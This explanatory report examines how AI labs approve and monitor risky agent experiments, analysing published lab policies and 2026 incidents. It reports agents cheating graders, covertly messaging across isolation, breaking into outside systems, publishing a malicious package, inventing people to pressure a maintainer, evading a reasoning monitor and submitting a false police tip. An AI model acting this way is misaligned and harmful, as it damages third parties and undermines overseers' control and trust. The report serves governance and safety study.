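# How AI labs review risky agent experiments by their own researchers

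## Which agent experiments are risky, and what does it mean to review them?

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps on its own toward a goal. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, constantly run agents in their own research. They train agents, measure what they can do and look for ways they misbehave. An agent experiment is any training run, evaluation or trial in which researchers let an agent act.

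Most of these experiments are routine, but a few have gone badly wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each disclosed that agents in their own security tests had broken into other organisations' computers. The labs had intended to run those tests. Someone had decided which model could attempt which task, and under what conditions, or had let the test go ahead without deciding. Outsiders seldom see how a lab makes that choice. In biology and medicine, standing committees make comparable choices. At US institutions, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews certain hazardous biological research, and an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it begins. Each approves a protocol, the written plan that the researcher must then follow.

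No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats a system as more agentic when its goals are harder, its environment is more complex, it adapts better to surprises and it needs less supervision. Supervision matters most to anyone reviewing an experiment, because the less people watch the system, the more depends on what they decided beforehand.

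### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a new model can break into computers, so that the lab can decide what protections the public version needs. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The evaluators invent a scenario, hide a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine in the network, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it, without specifying how.

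The researcher then picks a model and decides how much protection to leave on it. A released model has been through safety training and runs behind filters and monitors. These include classifiers, which are programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block, say, the writing of malware. Running a model with reduced safeguards means removing some of those filters and monitors. Researchers do this because a filter that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. OpenAI gave this explanation in July 2026 for switching off its production classifiers in a hacking evaluation. Some experiments go further and use a "helpful-only" model, which its developers designed to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that labs often use such models in-house for research.

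The next question is where the agent will act. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions, from editing a slide deck to running code. The researcher has to decide what the sandbox can connect to and which credentials (passwords and access keys) the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a default for security tests in which the sandbox has no internet access, its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection are stored outside the sandbox.

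In practice, a plan's statement that an agent has "no internet access" is an assumption until someone tests it. Many tasks require the agent to install software, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an in-house package service, which had internet access. Anthropic and an outside partner misunderstood each other, and test machines that the prompt described as offline had a live internet connection.

The agent also needs instructions. Anthropic now wants every prompt in a security test to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase the limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" applies however the network is set up, whereas "you do not have internet access" may turn out to be false, leaving the agent to make sense of the contradiction. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often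 look for other ways to complete it. The evaluation behind OpenAI's incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

Evaluators then run a test hundreds or thousands of times, because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. No person can read that many runs as they happen, so if the runs are monitored live, another program usually does it. This monitor reads the agent's actions, its network traffic and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

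An agent experiment produces a score and many transcripts, and the score can be misleading. Many of OpenAI's agents obtained the right flag by cheating. The company's grader did not check whether they had used the intended method, so researchers could identify the cheating only from the transcripts.

A training run goes through much the same stages as an evaluation, but it also changes how the model behaves afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on training environments, which are tasks with a scoring rule, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. A badly built environment can therefore teach the model to cheat. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix for various faults and let each back in only after it was fixed.

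Labs also use agents for their own work, often before the public can use the same model. This internal use can also serve as an experiment, because an engineer who gives a new model a week's worth of coding learns how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research and internal deployment are harder to tell apart than internal and external deployment.

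### What raises the risk

Seven features of an experiment should make a reviewer slow down.

- A pre-release model: its developers do not yet know what it can do, and it may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.
- Reduced safeguards: these remove the layer that might have caught a bad action, and Anthropic judged that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did in the incidents it reported in July.
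- Live internet: an error in a sealed sandbox damages a mock-up, while the same error online damages somebody's real system.
- Offensive security tasks: the agent has orders to attack something, and such tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, which are the traits that carry an agent past its limits.
- Long duration: a misreading in the first hour can steer everything after it, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted, by the count that Anthropic published in September 2026, between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work.
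- Many parallel agents: rare behaviour turns up if enough copies run, and the copies may combine. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, put at roughly 1,200 the number of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation and found a way to exchange messages.
- Power to change itself: a self-modifying agent can alter its own code, tools, instructions or training, so the system that a reviewer approved on Monday may not be the one running on Thursday.

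The evidence is stronger for the first six, which all figured in incidents that labs disclosed in 2026. For the seventh, Kwon and Casper argue that if an AI system can call on other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, then no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. That seems right, but they infer it from what internal systems have access to rather than from empirical evidence.

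These features often occur together. A hacking test of an unreleased model has three of them by design, and usually a fourth, because evaluators run so many copies. A reviewer who turned down every such experiment would stop the measurements that labs use to decide what a public model needs. Anthropic says that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment holds, which shifts the reviewer's attention from the model to the set-up. Live internet access is the easiest feature to remove. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed it from its internal evaluations in October 2026, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed it from the training of its frontier models the same month.

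### Reviewing a model, reviewing an experiment

When labs write about risk assessment, they mostly mean model-level review, a decision about a whole model, such as whether the company may release it or use it internally. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report examined how Claude Mythos Preview, if it had powerful access inside an organisation, might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. A model's capabilities usually prompt such a review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules class as "Critical".

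Experiment-level review is a decision about one planned experiment, made before it starts. The reviewer considers the whole plan, including the model, which of its filters are off, the sandbox, the number of runs and who is on call. Approving the model alone is not enough, because the same model can behave very differently in another set-up. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during hacking tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is one company's measurement on one kind of task, but even if the true factor were ten, a reviewer who knew only which model was used would have little idea of the risk.

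Some proposals fall in between. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would review individual runs, but only very large ones, and the thousands of smaller evaluations around each run would need another form of review.

A lab can review an experiment by approving it beforehand, monitoring it while it runs, or auditing the records afterwards. Shavit and colleagues made a similar distinction for an agent's individual actions, between human approval, automatic monitoring and a ledger for later inspection. Their cautions also apply to whole experiments. People who must approve many things quickly may stop examining them properly. Anything that people can check only afterwards should be easy to undo, so an audit alone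 is not enough when an agent could break into another company's systems.

Monitoring during a run helps only if an alert leads to a decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff determined that the evaluation did not need to stop. The tool worked, so the outcome depended on stop authority, the recognised power to halt a run and to decide whether it may restart. Anthropic has since given part of that power to a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic tried a newer monitor, which reads the chain of thought after a run, on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitor missed the most serious one because the model's written reasoning led the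 monitor, too, to treat everything as a simulation.

Audits can easily miss rare incidents, especially when they cover only a sample of transcripts. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A random sample of 100 of those transcripts would have had less than a 1-in-200 chance of including any of the six, and an even chance would have required a sample of about 15,000. Anthropic has said that before the summer it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The July review also overlooked a set of transcripts, and another break-in, from January, came to light only after staff assembled those records in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. An audit on that scale can establish a good deal about what happened,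 but it comes months too late to prevent it.

### Three situations that look alike from outside

A headline about an AI agent that hacked a company during a test fits three quite different events, and they call for different remedies.

One is an experiment run without the approval that a rule required. For instance, a researcher might start a helpful-only agent with internet access without getting the sign-off that the lab's policy requires. The remedy would be to detect such experiments and enforce the rule. There are very few clear public cases. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. This implies that Anthropic thinks the mistake is possible, but not that anyone has made it.

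Permitted experiments in which the agent takes an out-of-bounds action, meaning one that the experiment did not permit, are far better documented. They include the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins as well as milder episodes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Tighter containment and closer monitoring are the natural response, but an action can be out of bounds only if someone has set the bounds. In Anthropic's break-ins, the prompts never stated which systems were in scope, so the agents broke no stated limit, even though nobody at the company wanted real firms attacked. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the evaluators had deliberately given Claude internet access, so going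 online was within bounds, but some of what the model did there was not. A written protocol would make such cases much easier to judge.

The remaining case is an experiment that no rule required anyone to approve. It can have every risk feature listed above without breaking any policy. Kwon and Casper show how easily the law allows this. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. California's SB 53 does address internal use, but it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The duties they describe in these laws are mostly assessments, summaries and incident reports, so a lab could meet them all and still let a researcher start a risky run without anyone else's approval. Nobody can enforce an approval requirement in such cases until the lab or a legislature writes one.

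## Who may approve such an experiment under the labs' published policies?

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, has the final say on whether a model with dangerous capabilities may go into use. No one has a comparable published role for a single agent experiment with that model. A set of guidelines from September 2026 is a partial exception, but it covers only frontier training runs. The published rules at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also focus on models, though different people make the decisions at each lab.

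OpenAI's main policy document is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer rules for training. It does not appear to have published a revised *Preparedness Framework* by early December, so the 2025 version is probably still current.

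### What brings a model before OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. In each area it looks for a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Based on what the labs have disclosed, the break-ins of summer 2026 caused far less harm than that. An experiment can therefore do real damage to another company without being the kind of event the framework is meant to prevent.

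Review starts with a deployment, meaning that OpenAI puts a model or system into use. A new or updated deployment needs review if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no earlier safeguards report covers the resulting risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also includes a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), if the change makes the earlier reports out of date.

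Besides releases, the framework covers agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are "significant" and substantially extend what the best systems can do. If the company forecasts that a model might pose a severe risk before release, it reviews a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development.

OpenAI's framework uses words that need interpretation, such as "significant" and "substantial". When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. The SAG is a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

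### From a test score to a decision

The SAG works from written reports. For a model that falls under the framework, the process runs like this:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything that should affect how the SAG reads them.
3. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a study by an outside evaluator. A score informs the judgment without settling it.
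4. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could happen, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
5. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of use.
6. The chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects the recommendation.

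If a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, OpenAI staff may start work on safeguards before the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has made a finding. Most deployments may need few new safeguards, because OpenAI expects to reuse ones it has already tested.

The SAG advises leadership but has no veto. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Under its framework, OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. A determined chair could still make it harder for an executive to ignore a warning, since OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary.

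Only the board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is an effective check on a product launch, because a launch takes weeks to prepare and OpenAI can withdraw the model afterwards, but it is much less useful for an experiment that lasts a day and a half. The framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership, but someone must first recognise the emergency and bring it to the group.

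*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and includes OpenAI's response that the team remains. Disbanding the team would not change who holds the formal powers, since the framework gives them to the SAG, the leadership and the board. But it could lower the quality of the reports the SAG depends on.

### High and Critical

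The framework has two danger thresholds, which determine how early safeguards must be in place. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have suitable security controls while developing such a model and sufficient safeguards before deploying it.

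A model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The cybersecurity version describes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Here safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI ever intends a release. Until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it has to halt further development. (There is a Critical threshold for self-improvement too, with the same consequence.)

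The difference between High and Critical is large for anyone planning an agent experiment. Below Critical, most of the framework's safeguards take effect at deployment, so an experiment on an unreleased High model happens before those safeguards apply.

One partial exception is that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards, and that the text gives no required level of assurance. The first objection is right about the main table of thresholds. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, lists a safeguards report on misalignment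 as a "potential" response if a model can carry out long sequences of actions on its own and is High or Critical in any category. Because the policy doesn't clearly require that report, the first objection mostly stands.

Astra was the first real test of the Critical rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but continued other work on the model. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

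It is unclear whether a partial pause satisfied a rule that calls for a halt. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary controls when it announced the pause, so work that met them could continue. It listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. But the security appendix of the 2025 framework describes practices for High models only. OpenAI had also written there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that a Critical model requires, but it came out more than three weeks after the pause, so in August outsiders had no published Critical standard by which to judge the decision.

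An outsider also could not tell who had made it. OpenAI attributed the conclusion to its evaluations and to expert assessments. It did not mention the SAG in that announcement or in its longer one on 18 August about slowing its training. The group may well have met, but OpenAI did not publicly describe a recommendation or say who accepted it.

### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under laws such as California's frontier AI act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one. The two overlap a good deal; for example, the top cybersecurity tier in the new document repeats the older definition of Critical almost word for word.

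However, its threshold for harm is much lower. The risks it addresses include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses. For internal use, it covers only the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms.

If the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". That sentence doesn't name the approver, and for governance details the document refers to the 2025 framework, with its chief executive, advisory group and board. OpenAI must also record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. As written, this requirement applies to the model, but it would also be useful for experiments. The record for a hacking test, for example, could state that approval lapses if the sandbox turns out to have an internet connection.

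| Decision at OpenAI | What triggers review | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a frontier model | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing safeguards report covers | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Internal deployment of an agent | A substantial increase in the capability frontier | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board |
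| Further development of a model | The model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| One evaluation or trial of a model below Critical | No trigger of its own | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

### Where a single experiment fits

The researcher who wants to measure how well a new model can break into computers is not releasing it, so the first row of the table does not apply. The SAG could decide that a large batch of test agents is an internal deployment, but "deployment" ordinarily means use, and OpenAI tests a model to find out whether using it would be safe. If the model is below Critical, the third row does not apply either.

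The SAG will probably hear of the experiment eventually, because the score belongs in the Capabilities Report. By then the agents have finished.

The framework also creates a demand for such tests. To learn what a capable attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI calls for evaluating a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to defeat simplified versions of the company's own security controls, and proposes that testers train an adversarial agent to find out whether the monitors catch it.

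OpenAI has good reason to want such tests, but they involve reduced safeguards, offensive tasks or both. The framework that calls for them has no step where the SAG or anyone else approves the plan.

The security appendix contains the closest thing to such a step. For models at High, OpenAI promises to separate workloads from one another, limit access according to people's jobs and keep staff on call around the clock. Access to a model may require additional approvals, and more than one person should review and approve changes to critical infrastructure. This last rule might apply to an experiment that needed a new network connection, but it might not apply to one that used existing test machines, even if its agents were far more capable than any that had run on them before.

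In the May 2026 document, OpenAI listed sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default among its protections for unreleased models. The sandboxes in the Hugging Face incident had a restricted route out, through the package service. A reviewer looking at that particular experiment could have asked what the package service could reach, a question that checking the default setting would not have raised.

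OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the incident, the company concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it had considered its highest-risk work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. So OpenAI did rank its experiments by risk but ranked this one too low, and Pachocki's explanation suggests that it did so because it misjudged the model. A second reader of the plan might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the safeguards for an evaluation of hacking ability should not depend on a guess about that ability.

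After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. This is close to experiment-level review, done in an emergency and organised around security requirements. OpenAI did not publish who made the individual decisions.

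In September, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, senior leaders in research and safety would each be able to veto a run. The SAG has never had the power to veto a deployment.

For OpenAI before September 2026, there is good evidence that the published policies govern models rather than single experiments. The important exception is that once a model may be Critical, the rules cover all work on it, and in August OpenAI paused individual activities on that basis. Some people who follow these policies also claim that they leave single experiments to managers and security teams, but this is partly a guess. Security teams clearly have a role because they are responsible for the controls. But the framework does not give line managers the job of approving experiments, and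 OpenAI has not said that they do it. It is therefore unclear whether a researcher needs approval from a manager, a colleague, or anyone at all.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names two decision-makers, while OpenAI names one. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they decided to proceed, they first had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Version 3, from February 2026, gave a larger role to periodic risk reports, in which the company assesses the overall risk from its models and the measures it has taken to reduce that risk.

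According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in the August 2026 report were followed. That conclusion about the models depends on staff following the safeguards each time they set up a run. The incidents that Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier came from a misunderstanding about how particular tests were set up.

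Anthropic also reported, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that it ran a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version of the model to widespread internal use. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not do damage once it had access to internal systems. Few companies have described such a check, and it is useful because it comes before thousands of employees give the model work. But a day is short, and a model that behaves well in the review may behave differently months later in a hacking test with its filters off, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference between set-ups suggests.

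Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached such a level. In this review, the company argues from evidence that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced ability in AI research. The previous version, from February 2025, made corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council responsible for approving the company's response. As at OpenAI, the words "large-scale" matter because a single evaluation can be dangerous while it is still small.

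Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, gave a leadership team the authority to approve a release, ask for more testing or require further mitigations. Meta would stop developing a model that it judged to be at critical risk. It would not release a model at high risk, and would limit access to a core research team. The access limit makes sense as protection against outsiders, but it leaves the model with the people who run experiments on it, and the framework has no separate approval for those experiments.

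### What the unpublished rules may contain

Companies do not publish all their procedures, so a rule on experiments may have existed even though these documents do not mention one. There are definite signs that OpenAI has internal rules that outsiders have not seen. One was its ranking of workloads for monitoring. Another is its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines how staff assess a possible incident, determine its severity and notify the right teams under this plan, but does not name who may halt a run while they do so. Access to a sensitive model can also require additional approvals, which implies that someone is responsible for giving them.

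Large experiments probably face some internal check, because somebody has to allocate the expensive computing power they use, and a security team controls the credentials or network access they often need. Either check could stop a run, but neither requires anyone to read the whole plan and consider what the agents might do with everything they have been given. A researcher who already has the machines and credentials may never go through either check.

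The only decision from inside OpenAI's incident that has become public is that on-call staff chose not to stop the evaluation after the alert of 27 June. They evidently had the authority to let it continue, but it is less clear what information they had. A written protocol for the experiment would have let them compare the alert with what the agents had permission to do. OpenAI has not said whether there was one.

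## What went wrong in the permitted experiments of 2026?

The best-known incidents of 2026 all began in planned tests. Researchers chose the model, the tasks and the sandbox, but the agents did things that the plan prohibited or did not anticipate. In most cases, no person or program was monitoring the agents closely enough to stop them. OpenAI was a partial exception because its staff noticed trouble three times in the six weeks before the worst break-in, but the experiments either continued or resumed within days.

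### OpenAI: three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while attempting a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI described the benchmark run as routine testing. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used the model and OpenAI never intended to release it, so it was not due for a launch review, which might have led someone to examine it closely.

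The problems began in training two months earlier. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files stored online when its sandbox had no internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the in-house package service, one of the few things it could reach. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on that service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

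In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet in runs that did not allow it. This was the earliest warning anyone is known to have noticed, but training continued.

After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. By then they had traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. This is the hardest decision in the affair to defend. Still, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and an engineer on call may well have wondered whether the test was simply working as intended.

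Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic accidentally brought down the package service, which forced the next decision. On 5 July staff opened a security incident and found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board, one in May and one in June. Without that knowledge, the incident looked like a software flaw, and the response fits that view. Staff closed the known holes and told the supplier on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

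Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on the benchmark, roughly 1,200 used the new board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation provides an outside check on these counts, but it did not cover OpenAI's handling of the agents, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

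Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over a separate attack, in which agents had broken into the company's research systems and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in, and had found traces of OpenAI's package service while investigating. OpenAI learned from this exchange that the attack on Hugging Face had come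 from its own evaluation, a detail Willison (2026) singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every copy of this family of research models, even with the whole company trying. It halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the benchmark on 20 July. Staff reported that all work on the family had been shut down by 23 July, and the company ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July somebody found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

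### Anthropic: a partner's test machines

Anthropic began searching old transcripts for break-ins on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed one. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic traced them to six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, the earliest from April. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs hacking tests.

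These machines were online, although the prompt described them as offline and the exercise as a simulation. In four of the runs, Irregular had also given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. Agents that had trouble reaching the simulated company found the real one, broke in, and got access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run the agent published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security firm, whose credentials the agent then used. In the last case the agent scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

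The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had said nothing, these transcripts might still be unread.

Anthropic's September report added a fourth case, the January break-in that the July review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. So test machines that Anthropic believed were offline had been reaching the internet for about half a year, during tests of four different models. Anthropic regularly ran these tests before releasing a model, so the scores presumably informed decisions about those models while nobody knew that some of the agents had acted outside the test environment.

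The September report also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July Anthropic had judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the set-up had misled the models into attacking real systems. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers re-ran the models from partway through the transcripts with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model that had stopped by itself usually did not stop when researchers replayed its run, which suggests that the original outcome was lucky. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet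 as simulated, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

If the set-up was the whole problem, sealing the sandbox is enough, but if the model is also reckless, anyone reviewing such a test needs to plan for the sandbox failing. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that seems right, but its pre-release checks of the models had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

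### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October report described unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them belonging to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the summer's break-ins, but one is more awkward for a reviewer than any break-in.

On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the testers had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything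 destructive, but not filling in forms.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, more than two months after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when the company called them on 7 October. Police found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

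This experiment had few of the features that usually worry a lab. The model was small and already on sale, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. A lab that sorted its experiments by the power of the model would probably have approved this one without discussion. The one obvious risk was that the agent used the live internet, including pages that no tester had seen in advance. A reviewer might well have asked what would happen when the agent reached a form that a real person would read, though they would not have predicted a murder tip.

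### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the labs' models in much the same way as the labs do. To compare two simulated networks, it had seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, taken between 25 and 28 July in 10 of those runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

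In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and failed because a human was paying attention.

The agents reached the internet through open access that AISI had given them to download tools, not by escaping. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Staff had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, but did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved. No one told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

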